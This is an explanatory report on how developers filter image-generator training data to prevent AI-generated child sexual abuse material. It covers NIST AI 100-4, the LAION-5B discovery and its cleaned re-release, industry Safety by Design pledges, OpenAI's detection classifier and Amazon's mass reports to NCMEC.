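# Filtering training data to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material

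## The problem and the advice in NIST AI 100-4

Training data filtering means removing chosen items from a dataset before developers train an AI model on it. Developers of image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures, filter for many reasons. The most serious is to keep out child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Some generators have been trained on photographs of real abuse, and offenders use generators to produce more CSAM. AI-generated CSAM includes both wholly synthetic pictures and photographs of real children that someone has altered with a generative model. A model that has never been trained on CSAM should be worse at depicting it, but how much worse is hard to establish, partly because the law forbids testing a model by trying to generate CSAM.

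### How abusive pictures get into the data

Developers train an image generator on pairs of pictures and captions. In a common design, the diffusion model, the training software adds random noise to a picture and has the model estimate that noise, using the caption as a guide. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the next estimate will be slightly closer. After hundreds of millions or billions of pairs, the parameters hold associations between words and visual patterns. When a user requests an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the user's words. Engineers generally can't find and delete a single training picture in the finished parameters, which is a good reason to clean the data before training.

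The pairs come largely from the web. An automated crawler saves pages, and dataset makers then extract the image links and the text attached to each image, which serves as its caption. At that scale nobody looks at the pictures. If a host has not noticed or removed an abusive image on an open page, the crawler collects it like any other. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), a 2024 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites the best-known case, LAION-5B. This widely used dataset, drawn from the public web archive Common Crawl, contained real CSAM even though its developers had tried to remove explicit content.

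### The harm and its scale

Synthetic images can harm real children. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a 2025 paper, lists several ways this happens: training a model on CSAM, editing pictures of real children, and generating content that resembles an identifiable minor. The first and last of these harm survivors of past abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that takes reports of CSAM and works to have it removed, reports in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, its data for 2025, that the models are often trained on images of real victims and that its analysts often find new imagery of victims they already know. The IWF does not distinguish later training by offenders from a developer's original training, which is the only training a developer's filter can affect.

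Generators and editing tools also victimize children who had never been abused, since the tools can work from an ordinary photograph. Under-18s in the UK can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, published by the civil society project CADE. Those figures include older kinds of image editing, so they do not measure AI alone.

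NIST notes that photorealistic synthetic material, spread at scale, also makes it harder for investigators to identify and protect victims. An officer may search for a child who does not exist, or mistake a real child for a synthetic one. IWF analysts used to treat an overly polished look as a sign of AI, but in 2025 they found that this sign was no longer reliable because many generated images had become grainy, badly lit and ordinary-looking.

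The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first six months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512, counting only still images. The IWF's page for 2025 gives a slightly higher total of 4,586, which would make the rise about 38%. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the annual figure will be nearly three times that of 2025. These totals cover only the images that analysts assessed, and nobody knows what share of all AI-generated abuse images they represent. In 2025, AI-generated images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded, but it put 23% of them in its most severe category, compared with 15% of the other images.

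### Where the NIST report came from

NIST wrote its report in response to *Executive Order 14110* (2023), an order on the safe development and use of AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.5(a) called for a report on ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content (NIST, *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*). The submissions included *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, from Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two nonprofits that were then collecting child safety commitments from AI companies.

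NIST released a draft of NIST AI 100-4 on 29 April 2024, with comments due by 2 June. In it, NIST asked for studies of how well safeguards against CSAM work, including any difference between open and closed models. The US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST, published the final version on 20 November 2024. Section 5.1 of that version, which covers filtering, has no figure for how much any method reduces the risk.

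The report does not bind developers, and the regulatory research service DataGuidance describes its approaches as voluntary. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*, presents the CSAM measures as recommended best practices. NIST's own wording is more tentative. It calls them "emerging best practices and potential mitigations", and section 5.1 nearly always uses the verb "could".

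President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that his administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's citation record for the report, which credits it to Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues (2024), has no note of revision or withdrawal, but that does not confirm that the advice is current policy. The practical change for developers may be small, since following the advice was always voluntary.

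### Four ways to clean a dataset

Besides training data filtering, NIST covers filters on users' prompts and finished images, shared lists for recognising confirmed AI-generated abuse imagery, provenance marks that record a picture's origin, and model testing. Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The provider of a closed-weight model, which people can reach only through the provider's service, can check every prompt and output. Users of an open-weight model can more easily remove these checks, so any lasting protection has to be in the parameters.

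NIST begins with safety classifiers, models that score how likely an image is to be abusive or explicit. Developers first train a classifier on known, vetted CSAM, other sexually explicit content, and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. They then test the classifier on large datasets to measure its errors, run it over the training data, and remove the harmful content it identifies. Unlike a list of known images, a classifier can flag a picture that nobody has ever reported. However, possessing or accessing CSAM is generally illegal, and NIST makes the method subject to that law, so an ordinary developer cannot simply collect the examples needed to train the classifier.

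Two rates describe how well such a filter works. The detection rate, which NIST calls recall, is the share of target images that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of all other images that it wrongly flags. Take an invented dataset of one billion images, 1,000 of them abusive, and a classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 950 abusive images and leaves 50 behind. It also flags about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one flagged image in a thousand is abusive. (That proportion is the classifier's precision, which NIST also suggests measuring.)

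If the developers make the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of abusive images and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, 10 abusive images remain instead of 50, but the filter also removes about 20 million harmless pictures. The original rates would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of abusive and harmless images. But when only one picture in a million is abusive, even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Staff could review the flagged pictures by hand, but a million is a lot to review, and the law restricts who may look at some of them.

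Developers can also filter images by source. NIST suggests excluding content from websites known to host CSAM and NCII, or compiling datasets of malicious links. It covers both ideas in a single sentence and doesn't explain how they differ, but link lists are presumably more precise. Excluding a site also removes its harmless pages, whereas a list of links lets developers remove particular addresses on a large and otherwise ordinary host. The IWF keeps a list of web addresses for confirmed material. Both methods take much less work than classifying every image, but they require someone to have already found the offending page.

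A similar list can cover the pictures themselves. In hash matching, software computes a short code (a hash) from each file and compares it with the hashes of known CSAM, so nobody has to view the files. Three child protection bodies receive reports of CSAM and keep lists of hashes: the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, the IWF in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P). NIST discusses hashing outside its section on training data, as a way to stop confirmed AI-generated images from recirculating, but the same comparison works on a dataset.

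Hashes can be cryptographic or perceptual. A cryptographic hash is designed so that the slightest change to a file produces a completely different code. A match therefore means that the files are, for practical purposes, identical, but a copy that a website has resized will not match. A perceptual hash reflects what the picture looks like. One simple version shrinks the image to a coarse grid and records which cells are lighter than their neighbours. Compression or a change in brightness leaves most of that pattern intact, and the software counts two sufficiently similar codes as a match. It sometimes matches unrelated pictures or misses near-copies. Neither kind of hash can detect an abusive picture unless some version of it is already on a list.

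The remaining method is to train only on vetted data, such as licensed stock photographs and public domain works, instead of scraping the open web. Each picture is checked as it enters the collection, so developers don't have to search billions of unknown pictures for a few abusive ones. NIST warns that this method may be costly and may not be sufficient for training larger diffusion models.

### NIST's reservations

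"No practical automated classifier will have zero error," NIST writes, so every automated filter involves a tradeoff between missing abuse material and removing harmless training data. Existing "not safe for work" filters fail to remove some sexually explicit content. Current nudity classifiers work best when nudity is obvious, which suggests that they are more likely to miss abusive images without obvious nudity.

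People who label images for a classifier make errors, and these can be systematic. NIST cites a study in which most adults saw Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls of the same age. If labellers share that bias, a classifier trained on their labels may mistake a Black girl for an adult and leave the image of her abuse in the data. Adding a second labeller with the same bias would not correct this.

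NCII is even harder to filter. A sexual image of a child is abusive regardless of consent, and the image itself often shows that the subject is a child. Whether a sexual image of an adult is abusive or lawful depends on consent, which is usually not visible in the image. Better classifiers cannot solve this problem, because two images can look the same when only one subject agreed to publication. Developers can match images that victims have reported, or they can remove all sexual images of adults.

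However, NIST points to research in which large-scale filtering had unexpected side effects on performance and lowered image quality across tasks. The losses are probably uneven, because a classifier's false alarms tend to be pictures that resemble its target, such as a family's beach photographs.

NIST's most serious reservation would apply even to a perfect CSAM filter. Image generators can combine concepts that they saw only in separate training images, an ability called compositional generation. For example, a model can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen a photograph of one. NIST warns that a model could similarly combine what it learned from innocent images of children with what it learned from sexual images of adults. It could also produce a sexual image of a real adult who appears only fully clothed in the training data. Compositional generation also makes labelling harder,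 and NIST asks how a labeller should classify a picture of a toddler in a bathing suit, which is harmless in itself but might contribute to a harmful output.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) makes the same argument and tests filtering with a proxy concept, a harmless stand-in that researchers use because generating CSAM is illegal. If the danger is that a model can combine pictures of children with sexual images of adults, developers have to remove one or the other from the training data. Both categories are enormous and mostly lawful, so lists of known abuse material don't help find most of these images. Developers have to rely on classifiers instead, and the paper found that current detection methods cannot remove every image of a child from a dataset.

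## The LAION-5B dataset: discovery, withdrawal and cleaning

In 2022 the nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) published LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion pictures on the web. Each entry holds a picture's web address, its caption and details such as its dimensions. The pictures stay on their original sites, so developers must download them to train a model. Because web pages disappear, two developers who download the pictures a year apart end up with different training sets.

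Companies kept the largest collections of captioned images private. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) argued in *LAION-5B* that this prevented outside researchers from reproducing the leading models or checking the data for faults. They offered their dataset for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation.

The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B. Google trained an early research version of its Imagen generator on LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor, but never released that version. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it did not use LAION's data (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*).

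Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) says that the company Runway released one of the older versions of Stable Diffusion in October 2022, building on work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Stability AI supplied the computing power. Stability AI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, had paid for the work on LAION-5B.

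### The filters LAION had already applied

LAION started with about 50 billion images and discarded roughly 90% of them, mostly because the caption did not fit the picture. It judged the fit with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, which are similar when the content is similar. LAION also used CLIP to filter out illegal content. It kept pornography but tagged it, so that each user could decide what to exclude, and its classifier flagged about 3% of the images as "not safe for work". Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that "harmful images are likely to pass".

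David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology, later called the filters a missed opportunity. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that LAION had relied on its own list of unwanted terms, some of them legal concepts that an image model does not recognize. A child protection body could have helped LAION exclude all known CSAM during the dataset's assembly. LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that the team had tried to eliminate such material but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

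### The Stanford study

Thiel began work in September 2023, after an outside researcher had found a suspicious entry and could not get anyone to act on it. 404 Media describes a similar complaint that a user sent to Hugging Face in August 2022 and a LAION engineer answered seven months later. Thiel's first sample produced no matches.

The full study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), combined four methods. Thiel used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service, to look for known abuse images, including altered copies. NCMEC gave him access to cryptographic hashes, which added some exact matches. To find images that were not on any list, he used a search for pictures similar to confirmed ones and a classifier from Thorn.

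US law does not allow Thiel's team to view CSAM, even to check a result. The researchers therefore sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched and compared the pictures itself. They passed suspected items to C3P in Canada, whose analysts can legally view them and discard false alarms. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team reported its matches to NCMEC, and C3P confirmed them where it could.

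The study counted 3,226 suspected items. Outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. The other 2,218 were not necessarily false alarms, since a person's age is unclear in some images and C3P could not check everything.

Thiel's report calls the total a "significant undercount" because hash lists are incomplete, classifiers miss images, and the team had no access to the pictures as LAION had first collected them. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, but a developer who had downloaded the pictures earlier would still have had them. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% higher than his count, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times higher. No measurement supports that wider range, though Thiel knew the data well.

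### What the abuse images added to the models

Before the study, anti-abuse researchers had thought that image generators produced CSAM only through compositional generation, by combining adult pornography with harmless pictures of children. Thiel identified real abuse images as a second possible source, but he did not measure how much they contributed. He wrote that they probably influence a model's output, though not necessarily "drastically" beyond what the model can already do by combining concepts. Repeated copies of the same image are a particular concern because they reinforce a model's depiction of a specific victim.

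A direct measurement would require two models that differed only in whether their training data included the abuse images, and researchers would have to try to produce CSAM with both. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that US law generally bars AI developers from training on CSAM, let alone generating it.

It is also uncertain how many of the 3,226 items any particular model learned from. Stable Diffusion's developers used only parts of LAION-5B, and Stability AI objected that the study covered the whole dataset, while its models had used a filtered subset. That objection does not cover the older version, which Stability AI says it did not release. According to Thiel, the first Stable Diffusion models learned from a broad cross-section of the dataset that included explicit images, pictures of children and most of the CSAM he found. If so, the older version almost certainly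 learned from some real abuse images. It could probably have produced CSAM without them, since it had also learned from both lawful categories that compositional generation requires.

### Withdrawal and the dispute over disclosure

LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. It urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it but could not enforce this. Thorn later found what appeared to be another copy on Hugging Face, which disabled access after Thorn reported it.

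LAION (2024) complained that it learned of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the responsible organization first, so that it can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. LAION argued that Stanford should have done the same. Gizmodo reported that LAION withdrew the dataset after receiving an embargoed copy of the study. The two accounts are compatible if the copy came from a journalist. Stanford does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly.

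The complaint is partly justified, because people could keep downloading the dataset throughout the autumn while Stanford was confirming matches. But LAION withdrew the dataset before the study came out, so the links were no longer available on LAION's own site by then. Stanford also reported the links to NCMEC and C3P, which can press hosts to remove the pictures, and earlier complaints about the dataset had not led to a proper search.

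Thiel at first hoped to find the abusive links and have them deleted from the dataset. He came to see that a public record of which links had been removed would be a directory of abuse material. By the end of 2023 he thought the LAION datasets should be scrapped or substantially rebuilt, perhaps excluding either all explicit material or all images of children.

### Re-LAION-5B

On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. For the cleaning, the IWF and C3P together supplied about 16.2 million hashes, nearly all of them cryptographic hashes of images, and Thiel supplied a further 3,114. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed for the whole dataset in early 2023 to detect tampering with the pictures. It found 2,236 matching links without downloading anything or opening a link.

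| Source of hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | about 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | about 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All sources, without duplicates | about 16.2 million | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, so the sources presumably overlapped on 625 matches.

LAION also removed all 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information, although it could confirm only some of the privacy concerns. None of these links led to CSAM.

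LAION then removed far more than the lists required. It used classifier scores and keyword filters to remove about 65 million samples (1.1%) from the research version. It removed about 176 million (3.0%) from the safer version, including most of the pornography. For each of the 2,236 known matches, the research version lost about 29,000 samples and the safer version lost about 79,000.

Most of those samples were probably lawful, but removing them is a small loss for a dataset of this size, and LAION considers the effect on research insignificant. Removing them also partly solves Thiel's problem, because the known links are hidden among tens of millions of others. Someone with an old copy can delete everything that is missing from the new version without learning which entries were suspect. The wider filters may also have caught abuse images that were on no list, though nobody can say how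 many.

### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION describes 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners in July 2024. It reasons that many of the matched links must be dead, so fewer still led to abuse images. Elsewhere in the same announcement, LAION omits the restriction to links known to its partners and presents 2,236 as an upper limit on suspected CSAM in the original dataset, using it to reject estimates of "many thousands" of links.

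The broader claim doesn't follow, because the lists cover only images that someone has reported. The bound is doubtful even for known images, because LAION matched only cryptographic hashes and would have missed altered copies that Thiel's perceptual hashes could have caught.

By LAION's own figures, the C3P and IWF lists together account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 matches, so at least 1,089, almost half, were found only with Thiel's hashes. Some of these may be false alarms, since outside bodies had validated only about a third of his suspected items. His hashes also missed 522 links that the other lists caught. If each source missed hundreds of links that another one found, there are probably more that all of them missed.

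The overlap allows a rough estimate of the total number of abusive links. Thiel's hashes caught about 54% of the links that C3P and the IWF identified. If they caught the same share of all abusive links, his 1,714 matches would imply a total of just over 3,100. This method assumes that the sources are independent, but Thiel relied on C3P to confirm his findings. Shared information increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, while false positives among his matches make it too high. The estimate is too uncertain to replace LAION's figure of 2,236, but it is a good reason not to treat that figure as a maximum.

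The table shows that a developer who relied on the IWF's list alone, with exact matching, would have found 18 links. LAION concluded that current filters are not reliable enough on their own, and it advised anyone who builds a dataset from the web to obtain hash lists from expert bodies. Its experience suggests that developers should use several lists, and perceptual hashes wherever they can process the actual images.

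### Models already trained on the data

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that in August 2024 Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. In December 2023, he had told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, and that there were probably thousands based on the older Stable Diffusion version alone.

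Runway removed that version from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still public. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Users had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than six million times in one month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Another large hosting platform still offered it, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

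Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of information technology, told O'Brien and Hadero in 2023 that the model could not be taken back because so many people had it on their own computers. In October 2025 *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* described many older models without CSAM filtering as "still readily available". Kale and colleagues reported in 2026 that most AI-generated abuse material still came from open-source models.

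Removing a model from mainstream sites makes it harder to find and stops new users from coming across it by accident, but it may not deter committed offenders. Thorn reported in 2024 that the models these offenders used most were versions of the older Stable Diffusion that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography. It judged that careful filtering by the original developers would probably have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists had filtered their data too. Thorn still considers the original filtering essential, partly because a model that has learned from a child's abuse carries some trace of it into everything it generates.

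The surest remedy for an affected model is to retrain it from scratch on clean data. Kale and colleagues call this the gold standard, but it can be prohibitively expensive and slow because the developer must repeat the entire training run to undo the effect of a tiny fraction of the images. The people who discover the problem often did not build the model and may be unable to persuade its developer to retrain it. Retraining would also not prevent compositional generation if the new data still contained both images of children and adult pornography.

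Approximate "unlearning" takes less computation than retraining the model. Engineers adjust the finished model so that it no longer responds to an unwanted concept. Some methods need only a written description of that concept, so engineers can avoid any contact with CSAM. But carefully worded requests can bring the concept back, and the methods can establish only a probability that the model has lost it. Kale and colleagues argue that CSAM calls for exact unlearning, meaning a guarantee that the abuse images have no remaining effect on what the model produces. Even if unlearning succeeded, anyone who had kept the old version of the model could go on using it.

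## What companies promised and what they do

Four months after LAION withdrew its dataset, ten AI companies promised to keep CSAM out of their training data: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined them in July 2024, according to Thorn (2024). The promise is part of the Safety by Design principles, which Thorn and All Tech Is Human developed with several companies and published in April 2024.

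Some important companies are missing from the list. Hugging Face helped write the accompanying paper, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), but did not sign up with the others. Neither did Runway, which released the older Stable Diffusion version, or Black Forest Labs, which supplies Mistral AI's image generation.

### What the principles ask of training data

The signatories agreed to avoid data with a known risk of containing CSAM or child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), a broader term that includes sexualized pictures of children and grooming messages. They agreed to detect and remove any that got in anyway, and to report confirmed CSAM to the authorities. They also agreed to "address the risk" of training image, video and audio generators on both pictures of children and adult sexual content, since a model can combine the two.

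The paper gives practical steps for following these principles. Developers should know where each dataset came from, document how they check it and train their staff to do so. They should scan a dataset before training if they can't tell whether anyone has audited it, and scan data they already hold where possible. A developer that finds abuse images in a public dataset should tell its curators. If a company had followed that advice with LAION-5B in 2022, LAION might have learned of the images long before the Stanford study.

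The commitment on mixing content depicting children with adult sexual content is the vaguest. "Address the risk" could cover many measures, including blocking requests after training. The paper's measures are more specific. Developers of open-source models should make "best efforts" to keep the two kinds of content out of the same training data, and developers of de-aging tools, which make a person look younger, should leave out adult sexual content. Companies could endorse the principles without endorsing these measures, so a company with a closed-weight model could train on both kinds of content without clearly breaking its promise.

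### What the signatories report

The signatories also agreed to publish their progress. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic chose to report every three months, and the other eight chose once a year. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), published in March 2025, contains the third set of quarterly answers. Civitai and Invoke had no training data to clean because they host or run other companies' models. Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for films, had audited all of its datasets and found no CSAM. This is unsurprising because film studios supply its data and guarantee that it is legal, and moderators review every item.

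The first report to cover every signatory appeared in October 2025. The table shows what Portnoff and Simpson (2025) recorded about training data in *Safety by Design*.

| Company | Account of its training data | Figures given |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | Links to their own reports only | None |
| Anthropic | Setting up hash matching; has begun filtering explicit images from web crawls | None |
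| Civitai, Invoke | No training data of their own | Not applicable |
| Google | Hash matching and classifiers at several stages | "A number of" CSAM finds in 2025, reported to NCMEC |
| Meta | Filters every dataset except those it considers already safe | None |
| Metaphysic | Studio footage, with human review of every item | 100% audited, no CSAM found |
| Mistral AI | Classifiers remove all nudity; some websites excluded | 100% audited |
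| OpenAI | Removes CSAM and other harmful content | None |

Both 100% figures need qualification. Metaphysic's method would not work at the scale of a web crawl. Mistral AI's figure refers to its filter for nudity and other explicit content, and Portnoff and Simpson caution in a footnote that such a filter may not recognize CSAM. Abuse images often have low production values, and the people who make them may try to hide where they were taken. Mistral AI did not disclose how well its classifiers perform.

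Meta skips filtering when humans have fully reviewed a dataset, or when it has evidence that the source platform already removes CSAM by standard methods. It judges platforms partly by their terms of service and by what they publicly say they do. Abuse images from a platform with good policies but poor enforcement could therefore end up in Meta's training data.

Only Metaphysic described separating children from sexual content. It told Thorn that its detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate but that its tools for estimating age perform worse. Developers can avoid estimating ages by removing all sexual content, as some companies appear to do. OpenAI wrote to a US senator that it filters out sexually explicit material during training. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes using hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep out sexual content involving minors or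 adults. Neither company gave an error rate.

Thorn did not verify any of these accounts. It also has a stake in the subject because it sells detection tools to AI companies while collecting their progress reports. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, lists the filtering of "multiple training datasets" among the initiative's successes but gives no figure for images removed. It also calls for expert review and specialized CSAM tools of the kind Thorn sells, though NIST had also warned about relying on nudity classifiers.

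Thorn now publishes annual reports for companies "who choose to participate", a looser arrangement than the original promise. As of May 2026, its page had no 2026 report (Thorn, 2025). Stability AI is the most important company missing from the 2025 report, given its role in Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, Amazon and Microsoft each published their own transparency reports, but these are hard to compare because their formats differ.

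### How a developer can lawfully build a filter

Hash matching is the easiest method to use legally because it doesn't require collecting abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends NCMEC's hash lists, which cover known CSAM, other exploitative content and AI-generated CSAM. It also recommends an IWF matching service for eligible small businesses and startups.

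When a scan finds a match, the developer's legal duties depend on what kind of company it is. US law (18 USC 2258A) requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to report CSAM they discover and preserve it for investigators, but doesn't require them to search for it. A company that only trains models may not fall into either category, and Thorn advises developers to ask a lawyer. The uncertainty matters because a developer who has downloaded a web crawl may already possess illegal images without knowing it.

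Companies generally aren't allowed to hold CSAM, so they can train a classifier only with a partner that is, usually a hotline or the police. Some classifiers were trained on the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, and others on NCMEC's files. The few organizations with suitable images therefore decide who can build a classifier, and the classifier can miss kinds of material that their collections lack. Outside researchers can't easily check a classifier because they would need the same access.

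### OpenAI's classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier built this way and announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. NCMEC helped design it and gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing. The classifier scores images for CSAM and separately indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. Approved organizations can use it for free through OpenAI's servers.

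OpenAI compared its new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each image flagged for review would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse.

Three companies tried the classifier before the launch. At fal, which runs AI image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. Only SafetyKit's figure is a detection rate. Fal's 72% doesn't measure how many abusive images the classifier missed.

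OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how it performs and where it fails. It was the first model card for a CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, was OpenAI's launch partner.

OpenAI disclosed in the card that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). If a developer cleaned a dataset with this classifier, the abuse images left behind would disproportionately show Black children.

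The cause of the disparity is unknown. Labellers may see Black girls as older than they are, a concern NIST has raised, and the case files may also contain too few examples. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar biases in other companies' CSAM classifiers, but outsiders cannot check because those companies publish no comparable figures. The researchers' praise for OpenAI's openness is not wholly independent, since one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST. But the disparity is in OpenAI's own results, and OpenAI had little to gain by exaggerating it.

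The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. According to the model card, precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

That warning applies even more to training data. ROOST recommends the classifier to services that accept uploads or let people generate and edit pictures, and OpenAI and its partners tested it in that setting. None of the published results covers a web crawl, where abusive images are far rarer. A developer would also have to send billions of pictures to OpenAI, which approves only organizations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. The classifier might work better as a second check on pictures that a cheaper filter has already flagged.

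### Amazon's million reports

Amazon has scanned training data at full scale and reported every match. It sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025, according to a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation republished in The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). An automated tool compared pictures and videos, nearly all from outside sources such as the public web, with hashes of known CSAM. Amazon removed the matches before training its models.

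Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline for reports of child abuse material, told Bloomberg that the reports were "inactionable" because they contained almost no information about where the material came from. Without a web address, NCMEC couldn't ask a host to take a picture down or help the police trace whoever had posted it. The other companies that scanned training data had sent only "a handful of reports", but with more detail. Google and OpenAI said they had found and reported suspected CSAM, while Anthropic said it had searched but had reported none. Meta did not comment on whether it had found any.

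Amazon replied that it did not have the details NCMEC needed because of how it obtained the data. According to *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. It also told Bloomberg that it had deliberately matched loosely to avoid missing anything, which produced many false positives. NCMEC had learned about the false positives only days before.

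In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley on 22 April 2026, Amazon (2026) put the number of its reports to NCMEC at 1,098,047. Its staff had since reviewed the matches and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, or about one in 250. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671. It also gave NCMEC the web addresses of confirmed items where it had them, so at least some of the information missing from the reports was recoverable.

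The scan worked better for cleaning data than it might appear from these numbers. Amazon had checked billions of items. Even if it checked only two billion, the tool wrongly flagged about 0.05% of them, and losing a million harmless pictures makes little difference to a dataset that large. The loose matching may also have caught altered copies that exact matching would have missed. But Amazon made the mistake of using the same loose standard for reporting. Deleting a doubtful picture does a developer almost no harm, while a false report takes up the time of people who are trying to find abused children. Developers can avoid this by deleting every match and reporting only those that trained reviewers have confirmed. Amazon says it has since added more filters to reduce false positives.

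The 4,376 items confirmed in Amazon's data also show that LAION-5B was not an isolated case. The true number may be higher, because the scan checked only for known images.

### What happened to NCMEC's totals

Amazon's reports also distorted a widely quoted measure of AI-generated CSAM, NCMEC's count of AI-related reports. That count rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, but many readers took the increase to mean a surge in synthetic abuse images.

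A checkbox labelled "Generative AI" on NCMEC's reporting form caused confusion about how much AI-generated CSAM companies were reporting. Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for synthetic images, written requests for them, real photographs that someone uploaded to a chatbot, and matches in training data. The New York Times counted 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025 under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". Amazon filed 380,000 of those reports, or 78%. Supporters of a US Senate bill on CSAM in AI models then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading fast.

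NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was redesigning its systems to allow more detailed reports, but that companies would still decide what to include. Amazon had not supplied the files or their hashes. She thinks both share the blame, because Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences and NCMEC had known for at least a year that the checkbox was ambiguous.

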